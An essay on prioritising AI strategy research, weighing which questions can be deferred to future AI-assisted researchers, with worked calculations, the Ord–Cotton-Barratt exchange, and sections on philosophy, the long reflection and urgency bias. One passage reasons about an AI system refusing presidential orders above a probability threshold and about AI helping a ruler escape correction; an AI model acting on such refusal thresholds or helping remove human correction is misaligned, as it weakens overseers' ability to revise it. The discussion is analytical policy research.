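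To get AI help with research sooner, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest gathering good data in the relevant fields, writing well-defined questions, and building the software that lets a model work on them. Much of this is easier for people who have already done some strategy research, since they have examples of good and bad answers and can tell when a model's answer merely sounds right. According to *Which questions can't we punt*, stopping AI from overwhelming researchers with convincing nonsense is also an early challenge. Making AI more capable in general is a less attractive way to get this help sooner, because it also brings forward the decisions the help is meant to inform.

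AI help also has to reach the people who need it. When MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in March 2025, British and American civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the best models available to the public. They recommend changing procurement rules, agreeing confidentiality terms with AI companies and training staff before a crisis. This work is less exciting than designing laws for superintelligence, but while a ministry is still approving the software, its officials have to do without the better AI researchers they were counting on.

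It is not yet clear who will have superintelligent advice. It might be only the heads of a few AI companies, a small group within one country, or almost everybody if developers publish their models. MacAskill and Moorhouse favour wide access, except to dangerous knowledge such as how to design biological weapons, because it is hard to hold people to account when they alone have the best advice. Access also matters for deferral, because a researcher who leaves a question about limiting the power of AI companies to future AI may be leaving it to systems that those companies control.

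## What uncertainty about later help does to the argument

Researchers who defer a question can't be sure that anyone better equipped will ever take it up. Ord based his 2026 reply to *Which questions can't we punt* on this doubt. He thinks it substantially weakens the argument for deferring, though he agrees the argument would succeed if we knew for certain which topics would receive more than 100 times as much work as we could do, and receive it before anyone needed the results.

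Ord considers a question about a late stage of the transition to advanced AI and supposes only two outcomes are possible. Either later researchers do more than 100 times as much work on it as we could, which makes our work redundant, or they do no appreciable work on it and ours is worth as much as it seems. The second could happen if the intelligence explosion takes place inside one company that never asks the question, if answering it requires abilities that AI acquires late, or if people need the answer sooner than expected.

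Suppose redundant work keeps 1% of its value, which is roughly what logarithmic returns imply when the total amount of work grows a hundredfold. If there is a 50% chance that later work makes ours redundant, our work keeps on average 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.505 of its value, or about half. If the chance is 90%, it keeps 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109, which Ord rounds to a tenfold reduction.

| Chance that later work makes ours redundant | Value our work keeps |
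|---|---|
| 0% | 100% |
| 50% | 50.5% |
| 90% | 10.9% |
| 99% | 2.0% |
| 100% | 1.0% |

The full hundredfold discount is right only for someone certain that help will come. For someone 90% sure, the same work is worth almost eleven times as much.

### A factor, not a filter

Ord concludes that timing should be an important factor in choosing what to work on, but not a filter. Researchers would give late-stage questions less value but still compare them with the others, instead of ruling them out beforehand.

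The chance that later researchers will make work redundant matters because the value of one person's work varies so much between topics. Suppose a space lawyer could do work worth 30 units on how to divide up other solar systems, if later researchers didn't make it redundant, or work worth 10 units on which AI abilities will arrive first. If the chance of redundancy is 50%, her space work is worth about 15 units and she should continue it. At 90%, it is worth about 3 and she should switch. The two options are equally valuable at about 67%.

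Ord thinks it isn't that rare for the best topic in one category to be more than twice as good as the best in another. Nobody has measured this, but suppose that for the typical researcher the best late-stage topic and the best early one are equally good. Suppose also that for about two-thirds of researchers neither is more than three times as good as the other, and that the ratios follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. At a 50% chance of redundancy, about a quarter of researchers should still choose the late-stage topic. At 90%, only about one in fifty should, so for most people the factor would have nearly the same effect as a filter.

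### Dividing a field's effort

Unlike the lawyer, a whole field has to consider that each extra person working on a question adds less than the one before. Ord again assumes logarithmic returns, so one more unit of work on a question that has already received R units is worth 1/R. If q is the chance that later help fails to come, one more unit is worth q/R, ignoring the 1% of its value that redundant work keeps. The field does best when q/R is the same for every question, since otherwise it could gain by moving someone to a question where q/R is higher. So R should be proportional to q.

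If three equally important questions have a 0%, 50% and 90% chance of being made redundant by later help, each should get work in proportion to the chance that help doesn't come, which is 100%, 50% and 10%. Their shares are then 62.5%, 31.25% and 6.25%, or 50, 25 and 5 people in a field of 80 researchers. If the third question were five times as important as the others, it should get as much work as the second.

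Late-stage questions can together warrant a large share of the effort if there are many of them. If five questions will get no later help, twenty have a 90% chance of redundancy, and all are equally important, the twenty should get 2/7 of the effort, or about 23 of the 80 researchers. *Which questions can't we punt* recommends only a low-effort first attempt at the questions it defers. Ord thinks the mathematics supports more work than that, especially on topics that look more important or more tractable.

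### When the help is limited

Ord suspected that assuming either no help or an overwhelming amount might be affecting his result, and he wasn't sure how best to relax the assumption. The following calculation, which is not his, is one way to relax it.

Suppose a field has 10 units of work to divide between two equally important questions, and an extra unit on a question is worth 1 divided by the total units that question gets. The first question will get no later help. The second has a 90% chance of getting 10 more units later and a 10% chance of getting none. If the field gives x units to the second question now, an extra unit is worth 1/(10 − x) on the first question and, on average, 0.1/x + 0.9/(x + 10) on the second. Both equal 0.125 when x is 2, so the field should give the second question 2 units. If the 90% chance were of unlimited help, the last term would be zero, and the second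 question should get only about 0.9 units now.

| Further units that may come (90% chance) | Units the second question should get now |
|---|---|
| None | 5.0 |
| 5 | 3.1 |
| 10 | 2.0 |
| 100 | 1.0 |
| Unlimited | 0.9 |

Ord's simplification therefore makes little difference if later help is as large as he assumes, because even 100 further units, ten times the field's present effort, give nearly the same answer. It matters more for a question that would get only a small part of the new research capacity.

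If the 10 further units were certain to come, the second question should get nothing now, because later researchers would bring it level with the first on their own. It gets 2 units now only because there is a one-in-ten chance that those researchers never come.

These amounts include work already done. If each question had received one unit before the field divided its next 10, and later help would be unlimited, the second question should get only about 0.1 of the new units. A late-stage topic that people have studied for years may already have received its share.

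### Planning for the worlds without help

Cotton-Barratt replied that he agreed with Ord's mathematics and found the framework helpful, but he had two doubts. One was about treating the uncertainty as a "haircut", a flat reduction in the value of a topic. Early work on a late-stage question matters mostly if the later help doesn't come, so he thinks we should ask what would be useful in that case and how much influence we would have.

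The space lawyer's influence would depend on why the help failed. If one company were racing ahead in secret and had no interest in space law, her paper might not reach the people making the decisions. If AI were superb at engineering but poor at politics, ministers might have to license interstellar probes with little guidance except her paper. Suppose her work would achieve a third of what she had assumed in the first case and three times what she had assumed in the second. At a 90% chance of redundancy, it would then keep 4% of its value in the first case or 31% in the second, instead of 11%.

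Cotton-Barratt thinks worlds without timely help look significantly worse than worlds with it. We could have more influence in either kind, since a world in trouble has more to gain from good advice, but its people may be less able to follow it. He said he was unsure which kind gives us more influence, and that there were quite a few considerations on each side.

Thinking about these worlds can also change the work. The lawyer might draft a treaty that officials could use without an AI to adapt it, or stop working on how to divide solar systems and ask how somebody could gain control of space before good AI advice exists. *Which questions can't we punt* keeps questions like the one about control of space, which assume that a late-stage issue comes up early, while warning that such scenarios may be unusual. In 2015, Cotton-Barratt used similar reasoning to argue for more work on scenarios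 in which AI arrives early.

Ord accepted that this approach is technically correct, but was unsure how much it would change his simpler analysis. Someone already working on a late-stage topic can imagine that no advanced AI advice will arrive in time. He finds this harder when choosing between topics.

Cotton-Barratt also pointed out that people may be able to make later help more likely. Suppose help is 50% likely, and that an answer is worth 100 if help comes and 20 if we rely on our own work. Working on one question ourselves is then worth about 10. Raising the chance of help by one percentage point is worth about 1 for each question the help would reach, so it is the better project if help would reach more than ten questions. It is hard to know which projects would raise the chance by a whole point. Ord strongly agreed that this kind of work could be important, and thought its value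 was, if anything, easier to see if we treat the help as uncertain.

### How confident can anyone be?

Cotton-Barratt also doubted Ord's remark that it is hard to be more than 90% sure that very large amounts of work will be done later. If there is something like a technological singularity, he expects enormous progress in many areas, and some of the things people will eventually want to do are far harder than others. He thinks that once a useful thing has become very easy, we can sometimes be more than 90% sure that somebody will have done it, though he doesn't assume that people will do every useful thing as soon as they can.

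He compared this to people before the industrial revolution, who might reasonably have predicted far more capacity for thinking about space strategy before anyone went to the moon. They would have been right, because building the rocket took a rich industrial society, which also has far more scholars and officials. The analogy works well for settling other solar systems, which is so difficult that AI research would probably have advanced a long way first. It works less well for something like a seizure of power, which may need only moderately better AI than we have.

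Ord still found it hard to get above 90%, though he thought it possible for a few issues. He gave several ways the help could fail. Outsiders may not have access to the best tools. People may need the analysis earlier than expected because new ideas take time to spread. AI's abilities may develop unevenly, with engineering taking off substantially before conceptual and philosophical work. The research agents tested in 2026 fit this last possibility, since they did the engineering well but chose their directions badly.

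If these three failures were independent, a 90% chance of avoiding all of them would require each to have only about a 3.5% chance of occurring. If each had a 10% chance, the chance that the help comes would be 73%. But the failures may well occur together, since a company that keeps its best models to itself both denies outsiders access and leaves them less time to spread ideas. In that case, at least one failure is less likely than if they were independent.

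Cotton-Barratt suggested that he and Ord start from different pictures of the future. He imagines a default world in which strategic research gets its boost in good time, then considers deviations from it, whereas Ord treats that world as less special. Cotton-Barratt defends his default by arguing that people could build useful tools with present or near-term AI, that the tools are fairly obvious, and that enough people will want them. Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness* describes some of these tools, including one that would give everybody instant access to professional-grade political analysis.

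One reader with experience of scenario planning objected to the article's idea of having it "on tap". The reader wrote that the resulting documents are useful, but that much of the value often comes from getting the relevant people into a room to think about the future together. If so, tools that only produce the documents would replace less human work than they seem to.

The two therefore agree on the mathematics, on the importance of making help more likely and, at least in principle, on planning for worlds without help. Cotton-Barratt doesn't want to rely entirely on timely help either, and proposes committing only a "chunk" of the overall effort to the assumption that it will come. They still disagree about how likely help is, and especially about how often anyone can be more than 90% sure of it.

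The discount changes fastest when confidence in later help is high. Going from 50% to 59% cuts the value of early work by less than a fifth, but going from 90% to 99% cuts it by more than four fifths. Nobody has a record of forecasts about intelligence explosions that would show whether they can tell 90% from 99%. A researcher who gives equal weight to a colleague's 70% and another's 99% should use the average, 84.5%, at which early work keeps about 16% of its value. Ordinary self-doubt therefore favours Ord's conclusion, except on questions where almost everyone who has thought about them is very confident.

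### If returns are not logarithmic

Ord's shares depend on logarithmic returns, for which there is some evidence. In an essay for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Cotton-Barratt proposed a "law of logarithmic returns" for fields containing many different problems. He cites Nicholas Rescher's observation that first-rate scientific discoveries come at a steady rate while the resources spent on science grow exponentially. US drug approvals have followed much the same pattern, though there may be other reasons for that.

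In a companion essay, Cotton-Barratt explains why this might happen. Suppose the problems in a field range in difficulty over several orders of magnitude, with a similar number at each order of magnitude, and the harder ones aren't generally more valuable. Solving all the problems at one order of magnitude then takes ten times as much work as solving those at the one below, but yields about the same benefit.

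He expects the law to fail at the beginning and end of a field. Roland Wagner-Döbler found logarithmic behaviour in mature fields and square-root behaviour in new ones, although he counted first-rate contributors, whose number may be a poor measure of progress. If AI strategy, as a new field, has square-root returns, four times as much work brings twice the benefit, and effort should be proportional to q² instead of q. The three questions should then get about 79%, 20% and 1% of the effort.

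Under square-root returns, redundant work keeps about 10% of its value instead of 1%, so an extra project with a 90% chance of being redundant keeps 19% of its value instead of 11%. The third question still gets less effort, because the value of the next person's work rises only slowly as people leave a question, and the field has to move many more people off it before moving another stops helping.

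The square root also follows from an equation economists use for technological progress. *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) gives it as (1/A)(dA/dt) = θA^(−β)I^λ, where A is the level of a technology, I is the research effort at a given time, and θ is a constant. The larger β is, the faster new ideas become hard to find. If λ is 1, A eventually grows in proportion to the total research done so far, raised to the power 1/β, which is a square root when β is 2. The returns are still logarithmic for someone who values percentage improvements in A instead of its level, so the right curve depends partly on what one values.

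If λ is less than 1, a large workforce is less productive per person than a small one. In the earlier example, ten people worked for five years and the equivalent of 1,000 people then took over for one. An extra year of early work kept 60/1,050, or about 6%, of the value it would have had if the ten had carried on alone for all six years. If λ is 0.5, the larger workforce makes progress only 10 times as fast as the ten, instead of 100 times. Its one year then adds as much as ten years of their work, for a total of 15 years' worth instead of 6, so an extra year of early work keeps 6/15, or 40%, of its value. AI that thinks faster, instead of running in more copies, might avoid much of this loss of productivity.

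Returns to thinking can also be worse than logarithmic. The forum post *Better than logarithmic returns to reasoning* considers someone who keeps thinking about what to do without gathering new data. A day of thought gives a better plan than five minutes, but a century would presumably give one barely better than a year. If the quality of proposals follows a bell curve and the person picks the best one, its quality rises only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of proposals. As an example of sharply diminishing returns, suppose each doubling of work halves the distance to a perfect answer. The shares of effort should then be proportional to the square root of q, which makes them more even.

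| Returns to research | No later help | 50% chance of redundancy | 90% chance of redundancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Square root | 79% | 20% | 1% |
| Logarithmic | 62.5% | 31.25% | 6.25% |
| Each doubling halves the distance to a perfect answer | 49% | 35% | 16% |

AI strategy could belong in the square-root row or either of the last two rows, because it is a new field but consists largely of thinking about the same limited evidence. In the field of 80 researchers, the question with a 90% chance of becoming redundant would get less than one researcher if the square-root row applies and about twelve if the bottom row does.

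None of these curves fits a question where partial work is useless. If a study needs three people for two years, giving it one person for two years achieves nothing, so the field should either fund the whole study or not start it.

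## Whether philosophical and foundational questions can wait

Philosophical questions are the ones people most often call deferrable. Bostrom, for example, suggested leaving some of the eternal questions to more competent successors. Wei Dai points out in *Some Thoughts on Metaphilosophy* that humanity has worked on some philosophical questions for hundreds or thousands of years without reaching final solutions. If a question has been open for 2,000 years, another ten years adds half a percent to the wait, and ten more years of work by today's philosophers probably won't settle it.

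Slow progress would be a reason to start early if somebody needed the answer by a particular date. So the case for waiting also assumes that nobody will soon need the answer to make an important decision.

### The long reflection

Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill have suggested postponing such decisions until after a period they call the long reflection. People would first make extinction and other permanent disasters very unlikely. They would then work out what was worth doing with the galaxy before doing anything as irreversible as settling it. The Effective Altruism Forum's wiki entry *Long reflection* lists proposed lengths from centuries to millions of years. In 2018 MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years.

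Even 10,000 years of debate about philosophical questions would be short compared with how long civilisation might last. If civilisation could last a billion years, the debate would take up 0.001% of that time, and would be worthwhile if it made the rest better by slightly more than 0.001%.

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that anyone could hold the big decisions back for so long. *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection* quotes him arguing that irreversible change is quite common. Many small choices influence one another, and within a few decades they can add up to changes that are extremely hard to reverse. Preventing this for centuries would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing nuclear war or pandemics. The wiki entry *Long reflection* records the objection that making humanity safe would require irreversible decisions about space, global government and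 human enhancement, the same decisions people were supposed to reflect on first.

According to *For A Deep Reflection*, a post by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog, Ord never meant the idea as an exact proposal, but still thinks humanity should aim for something like it. A modest version would forbid only a few acts, such as sending settlement probes out of the Solar System, which MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest banning temporarily. The slow changes Hanson describes would continue under such a ban, so the people who eventually decided how to settle the galaxy might have very different values from ours. We could still defer the question, because that only requires the decision to stay open.

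The proposed length of the reflection has shrunk as people have come to expect more from AI. Stefan Torges, in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter in November 2026, notes that some thinkers now take seriously the idea that it might last only weeks or months, because superintelligent AI could do much of the thinking. He objects that this treats two activities as one, which he calls learning and becoming. Learning means forming more accurate beliefs, and AI could speed it up enormously. Becoming means changing what one values.

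Suppose an AI simulates a woman's future and tells her that, if she meditated for long enough, she would see the world as perfect and stop wanting to improve it. After hearing this, she still wants to improve it. Torges argues that the years of meditation would change her values, and that hearing about the result is no substitute for meditating. The AI might also find that a different kind of reflection would lead her to different values, and it couldn't tell her which kind to trust. Even if there are moral facts and the AI discovers them, she may not be motivated to act on them.

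If Torges is right, better AI will speed up only part of moral philosophy. The other part takes about as long whenever people do it, and a research grant today wouldn't finish it either. His argument mainly implies that people who want to make up their own minds about the far future will need the important choices to stay open for much longer than a few months.

### What a moral answer is worth

In *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Ord apply the value of information to moral questions. The calculation works as it does for factual questions, except that moral views replace states of the world.

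Suppose a foundation must give £1 million either to a clinic or to a campaign for better conditions for farmed hens. It knows what each would achieve, but not how much a hen's suffering matters. The campaign is worth 100 if hens matter a great deal and 20 if they matter little, while the clinic is worth 60 either way. The foundation thinks there is a 30% chance that hens matter a great deal, so the campaign's expected value is 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 20 = 44, and it chooses the clinic. If it learned the answer before choosing, it could expect 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 60 = 72. The answer is therefore worth 12, and the foundation could spend up to a sixth of the grant on finding it.

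The foundation can't buy a perfect answer to a moral question, but it could fund a year of a philosopher's work. That work might have a one in five chance of raising the foundation's confidence that hens matter from 30% to 70%, and would otherwise lower it to 20%. At 70% the campaign is worth 76, 16 more than the clinic, so the year's work is worth 0.2 × 16 = 3.2, or about 5% of the grant. If the work could only move the foundation's confidence to 10% or 50%, it would be worth nothing, because even at 50% the campaign is no better than the clinic.

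A foundation that makes the same grant every year loses up to 12 units for each year that the answer is late, just as a health service loses the benefit to each year's patients. An ancient question can therefore be time-sensitive for someone who is already spending money on it. (The calculation also assumes that a unit of value on one moral view is comparable with a unit on another, a difficulty that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord discuss at length.)

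### Acting before philosophers agree

AI developers, like foundations, have to act on moral assumptions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of an AI system told both to obey the US Constitution and to follow the President's orders. When it's unclear whether an order is constitutional, whatever the system does will imply a view about where political authority comes from. Its developers will have taken a side in a debate philosophers have had for centuries, even if they never discussed the question.

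However, they may only need a rule they can revise later. Suppose they think that wrongly obeying an unconstitutional order is nine times as bad as wrongly refusing a lawful one. The system should then refuse whenever the chance that the order is unconstitutional is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Someone who thought obeying was only four times as bad would set the threshold at 20%, and someone who thought it was nineteen times as bad would set it at 5%. People with these three views disagree considerably about political authority, but they would all have the system refuse an order with a 60% chance of being unconstitutional and obey one with a 1% chance. They disagree only about orders between 5% and 20%, and for those the system could wait for a court to rule.

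This is a good reply as long as somebody can still change the rule. Developers can correct a system next month if it misjudges an order about office procurement, but if it helps a President rule without the courts, the people who would have corrected it may no longer have any say. MacAskill and Moorhouse also warn that a regime could preserve its values by copying them exactly into the AI systems that support it, much as scriptures and constitutions have helped older institutions last.

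So the urgent part of the question is which orders, if the system obeyed them, would leave no one able to revise its instructions. That is still difficult, but much smaller than the question of what makes a government legitimate. MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask what an AI should do when honesty conflicts with harmlessness. An interim rule should usually be enough there, because developers can still retrain a system that is slightly too blunt with its users.

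### Will later researchers be better at philosophy?

Deferring a question makes more sense if the people or machines who take it up later will be better at answering it. Dai (2019), in *The Argument from Philosophical Difficulty*, argues that a good long-term future seems to require right answers to many philosophical questions that are hard for us. Hardly anyone would expect us to solve all the important ones in time to program the solutions into AI. If AI is to find the answers instead, it has to be good at philosophy, but it may get better at science and engineering much sooner. One reason is that mistakes are easier to prove in engineering than in philosophy, where a theory can be wrong for centuries without anyone being able to show it. Another is that companies have more to gain from automating engineering.

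Dai's deeper worry is about metaphilosophy, the study of how philosophy makes progress. Mathematicians can say what makes a proof valid, but philosophers have no comparable account of what makes a philosophical argument good. Without one, we might not be able to tell whether an AI had found the right answer or merely a persuasive one.

In *A Conflict Between AI Alignment and Philosophical Competence*, Dai adds that good alignment research seems to require a correct understanding of what values are. Philosophers have no settled account of this, so he thinks the right attitude for now is confusion or uncertainty. This argument has made him less hopeful about AI that is both aligned and very good at philosophy, although he came to the argument recently and isn't sure how much weight to give it.

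Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, is more hopeful, and gives about a 60% chance that people could in principle build AI that finds the right answers to important moral questions. Philosophy needs few experiments, so an AI that was good at it could work quickly. Humans also know things that nobody can verify directly, such as that the universe is billions of years old and didn't appear five minutes ago with false evidence of its age. Evolution didn't select our ancestors for philosophical ability, so people who deliberately build it into AI might do better. These are reasonable arguments that AI could become good at philosophy, but Bentham's Bulldog doesn't say when, and AI that became good at it late would not help with earlier decisions.

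The post also describes two ways of getting there. In one, human philosophers grade AI systems on the quality of their reasoning, whatever their conclusions, and developers use the grades to train better systems, which then grade the next ones. This requires people to recognise better philosophy than they can write, which is plausible, since many more people can tell that a philosopher is brilliant than can match one. But errors could build up. If each round has a 95% chance of rewarding good reasoning over persuasive writing, the chance that ten rounds in a row do so is about 60%. On a Forethought podcast, MacAskill's co-author Fin Moorhouse was sceptical that this kind of repeated self-evaluation works as well as it needs to.

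The researcher Carl Shulman proposed the other plan. Developers would train several AI systems to reason in different ways, for example by giving more weight to intuition or to simplicity. They would test which systems did best on questions with checkable answers, in subjects such as mathematics and forecasting, and then ask those systems about philosophy. Bentham's Bulldog considers this arguably the most promising plan but admits that it might fail, because good reasoning may not lead to the right moral view without the right intuitions to start from.

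Agreement between systems built in these different ways would be some evidence that they had found the truth. It would be weaker evidence if they had all learned from the same human writing, since they might share our mistakes.

Part of Dai's argument is that philosophers make slow progress, and he concludes from this that it makes sense to use philosophy to look for faster ways of solving problems. Even if he is right, it doesn't follow that today's philosophers should try to answer the great questions before AI arrives. Somebody could start looking for faster methods now, without first settling those questions, by collecting philosophical arguments whose faults took experts years to find and testing whether AI systems find them too. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, makes a related suggestion in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, where he treats the ability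 to do philosophy as something to build into AI.

### Concepts that later research will use

Some foundational questions are worth answering early because other research depends on them. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob would defer most questions about the later stages of AI, but they keep several of these foundational questions on their list, such as how we should think about a system made up of other AI systems, or of people and AI together.

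One of their reasons is that better concepts would help with questions that can't wait. We tend to describe the limits on a ruler's power in terms of soldiers and officials who might refuse an order. If an AI system does the officials' work, it isn't obvious what counts as a refusal, or who is responsible for it. Researchers who want to repair those limits in time need to be able to describe how they are failing.

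The other reason is that AI may be able to do strategic research within an existing set of concepts before it can devise new ones. In another article for the Forethought newsletter, Cotton-Barratt argues that agents will soon be able to run a great many alignment experiments, but that deciding what the experiments should measure is harder to automate because there is no reliable signal of progress. A bad choice could do real damage, since thousands of agents might then optimise for the wrong measure. The poor judgement of the research agents tested in 2026 is consistent with this argument.

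Conceptual work is also discounted less than other early research. In the earlier example, where research capacity grows to the equivalent of 1,000 people, a year of one researcher's ordinary work saves the larger workforce about nine hours. If she instead spends the year developing a concept that makes the larger workforce 1% more productive, she adds ten researcher-years for every year the workforce uses the concept, and this gain grows with the workforce.

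This benefit lasts only until AI can devise equally good concepts itself. If that happens a month after the larger workforce arrives, her year of work will have added ten twelfths of a researcher-year, which is less than the year she spent. If it takes three years, her work will have added thirty researcher-years. The value of the exception depends mostly on the length of this gap, which nobody knows.

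Foundational work can also start too late. Cotton-Barratt, Hadshar and Vaintrob note that it can take a long time to become useful, so it may not help with the immediate future. They think one of their questions, how beings of vastly different sizes and abilities could live together well, might need so many successive steps that people should begin now, although the answer may not matter until much later. This case for starting early is weaker than the one about what to measure, because it relies on knowing that those steps can't be sped up.

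Almost any philosopher could describe her subject as foundational, so it seems fair to ask her which later research would go differently if she succeeded. Someone studying what it means for an AI to deceive a person can point to tests for deception that developers already run, but someone studying whether numbers exist would probably struggle to name an example.

### Dividing population ethics

A subject can contain both urgent questions and questions that can wait. Population ethics compares outcomes in which different people, or different numbers of people, exist. MacAskill and Moorhouse list it among subjects we know we don't fully understand.

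Suppose a funder with £25 million can either save 5,000 lives at £5,000 each or pay for work that makes human extinction slightly less likely. If the work reduces the chance of extinction by one in a million, it saves on average 8,000 of the 8 billion people now alive, and the funder should prefer it even without considering population ethics. If it reduces the chance by one in ten million, it saves only 800 on average, and the choice depends on whether it is also a loss if future people never exist.

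Suppose extinction would prevent 100 billion future lives. Reducing its chance by one in ten million then also preserves 10,000 of those lives on average, which makes up the missing 4,200 if each counts at least 42% as much as a life saved today. The funder doesn't need a complete theory, only a view about whether the figure is above or below 42%. (Someone who expects most future lives to be miserable would reach a different answer, but that is mainly a disagreement about the future.)

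If the funder thinks future lives are equally likely to count fully or not at all, preventing extinction is worth 5,800 lives on average, so the funder should choose it. If it could find out which view was true before spending the money, the expected value of its choice would rise to 7,900 lives. The answer is therefore worth up to 2,100 lives for a single grant, but only if it comes before the money is spent. Philosophers probably won't settle the question in time, and the funder might learn more from a better estimate of the risk, since a tenfold change in that estimate would be enough to determine the choice.

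The funder can leave the rest of population ethics alone. If more total happiness is always better, then an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living is better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Many people find this hard to accept, but the alternatives also have awkward consequences. If people ever decide how to fill other solar systems, they will need an answer, and perhaps a way to compare infinite populations. The funder needs neither, because extinction would prevent both the enormous population and the excellent one. These questions can wait as long as nobody launches probes designed to act on one of the answers.

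## Objections to choosing questions by urgency

A philosopher who studies infinite populations may object to the idea that her subject can wait until somebody launches a probe. She might argue that urgent work always displaces important work, or that nobody can tell beforehand which ideas will prove useful. These are objections to the principle of choosing by urgency, so they would still apply if every date and value in the earlier examples were right.

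### The feeling of urgency

People often choose an urgent task even when they know it pays less. *The Mere Urgency Effect* (Zhu, Yang and Hsee, 2018) demonstrated this in five experiments. A Washington Post article republished by ScienceAlert describes one, with 124 people, in which participants chose between writing product reviews for three chocolates or for five. When the tasks differed only in pay, almost everyone chose five. The researchers told other participants that they had ten minutes to do the three-chocolate task and 24 hours to do the five-chocolate one, and 31% of them chose three. *Mere Urgency Effect*, from the marketing newsletter Why We Buy, puts the share who chose three without a deadline at 13.3%, so the deadline seems to have changed about 18 choices in 100.

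Doing an urgent task first can make sense if it is easier, if its reward is more certain, or if there may be time for the important task afterwards. Zhu, Yang and Hsee controlled for these reasons and still found that people favoured urgent tasks over important ones, whether the reward was chocolates or money. People who felt busy were especially likely to do so.

Participants could choose only one task, so those who took the urgent one gave up five chocolates to gain three. Anyone who had worked out what they would lose by delaying each task would have chosen the five. A deadline is a reason to do the smaller task first only if the larger one can still be done afterwards. The experiments therefore count against relying on the feeling of urgency, and if anything they support calculating what delay would lose.

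The people who draw up lists of research questions have the same feeling, though. If a committee scores each question for urgency from one to five, a question with a date attached will probably score well even if little depends on it, and one without a date will score badly even if every year of delay does harm. Zhu told the Post that she used to put off her annual medical check-up, which could save her life, because it had no deadline and there was always a paper due the next day. Questions about repeated decisions, such as how to treat a common disease, also matter but have no deadline. A committee could guard against this bias by avoiding the word "urgent" and asking what people will lose if the answer comes two years late.

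### Uses that nobody foresaw

Abraham Flexner, the first director of the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, made the best-known case against choosing research by its usefulness. In *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge* (1939), he argued that many of the most useful discoveries had come from people following only their curiosity. He thought that Guglielmo Marconi deserved little credit for radio, since James Clerk Maxwell and Heinrich Hertz had already done the physics without thinking about its use, and somebody was bound to do the rest.

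Number theory is the other standard example. RSA, an encryption method that three computer scientists devised in 1977, depends on a theorem that Leonhard Euler published in 1763. Euler could not have foreseen the theorem's use in protecting credit card numbers sent between computers.

But if mathematicians had discovered Euler's theorem in 1900, they would still have had it in time for RSA. The example shows that usefulness is hard to foresee, but also that a useful answer may be able to wait more than a century. Radio is a better example for Flexner, because Marconi was sending signals within about ten years of Hertz's experiments, so a delay to Hertz might well have delayed radio too. Number theorists could also reply that the theorem was one step in a long series. If everyone had waited to start on number theory until computers needed encryption, they would have had two centuries of mathematics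 to catch up on.

Famous cases can't show how often curiosity-driven research proves useful, because people rarely write about the research that stayed useless. Li, Azoulay and Sampat (2017), in *The applied value of public investments in biomedical research*, examined 365,380 grants, nearly all those that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) made between 1980 and 2007. Of these grants, 8.4% were directly acknowledged in a patent, 31% produced research cited in a private company's patent, and 5% produced research cited in a patent on a marketed drug.

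They then compared basic with applied research in several ways. Companies' patents cited research from 35% of the grants aimed at a disease and from 30% of the others. Grants for research on patients did no better than the rest, and grants the NIH had specifically asked for did only slightly better, if at all. Basic research that led to drugs may have taken longer to do so, but drug patents kept citing it after citations of the applied research had levelled off.

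If choosing a practical topic raises the chance of use only from 30% to 35%, it isn't worth much effort. A field that spent more than a seventh of its time choosing topics would do better not to choose, because six-sevenths of 35% is 30%. However, the grants behind these figures had all beaten other proposals, so the figures don't show that unselected research would do as well. A company may also cite a paper for legal reasons without having learned much from it.

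The figures also don't show when anyone needed the research. Someone ranking questions by urgency has to predict, for example, that a minister will decide about the seabed in three years, which is much easier than predicting which work on worms will lead to a drug. So Flexner's argument, though strong against people who claim to know which research will be useless, is weaker against people who say only that one answer has a known use by a known date.

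80,000 Hours makes a similar claim for macrostrategy, crediting researchers with raising several subjects that few people had considered relevant to policy five or ten years earlier. For instance, Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom wrote about whether AI systems might deserve moral consideration, and Anthropic now has AI welfare on its agenda. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng's work led to the field of wild animal welfare. These are real successes, but 80,000 Hours chose them to recommend a career, and it doesn't count the speculative topics that led to nothing. It is also hard to tell how much the work sped things up, since people might have started to wonder about AI welfare anyway once they were talking to AI systems every day.

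80,000 Hours concludes that the field should have a portfolio, with some people looking far ahead. The share of effort they should get depends on how much of the research's unforeseen value would be lost by waiting. Suppose half the value of a field's research comes from answers that people can rank and that can't wait, and half from uses that nobody can foresee. If waiting would destroy a fifth of the unforeseen half, then 50% of the total value is at stake in the first kind of research and 10% in the second. With logarithmic returns, effort should be proportional to the value at stake, so about a sixth of it should go to research that nobody has ranked. If waiting would destroy half of the unforeseen value, that share rises to a third.

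Nobody has measured these quantities. Leaving between a tenth and a third of research unranked seems defensible for a field like macrostrategy, but leaving most of it unranked would be hard to justify. The unforeseen uses would have to be worth more than the foreseen ones, even after allowing for the many unforeseen uses that, like RSA, could have waited.

### Haste and quality

Rushing to meet a deadline may make a study less accurate, and even a small loss of accuracy can greatly reduce its value. In the 100/40 example, cutting a study's accuracy from 80% to 75% reduces its value from 5.6 to 3, and at 70% it is worth only 0.4. If hurrying lowers accuracy by five percentage points, it makes sense only when the slower study has less than about a 54% chance of arriving in time, and if it lowers accuracy by ten points, it almost never makes sense.

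Quality can suffer when research is urgent, as it seems to have in the first months of Covid-19. In *Methodological quality of COVID-19 clinical research*, Jung, Di Santo and colleagues (2021) matched 539 clinical papers on the disease with 539 papers of the same design that the same journals had published the year before. The journals took a median of 13 days to accept the Covid-19 papers, compared with 110 days for the earlier ones. The Covid-19 papers scored lower on standard checklists of method.

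| Type of study | Covid-19 papers | Earlier papers |
|---|---|---|
| Case series, describing patients without a comparison group (out of 5) | 3.3 | 4.3 |
| Cohort studies, following groups of people over time (out of 8) | 5.8 | 7.1 |
| Case–control studies, comparing people who have a condition with people who don't (out of 8) | 5.4 | 6.6 |

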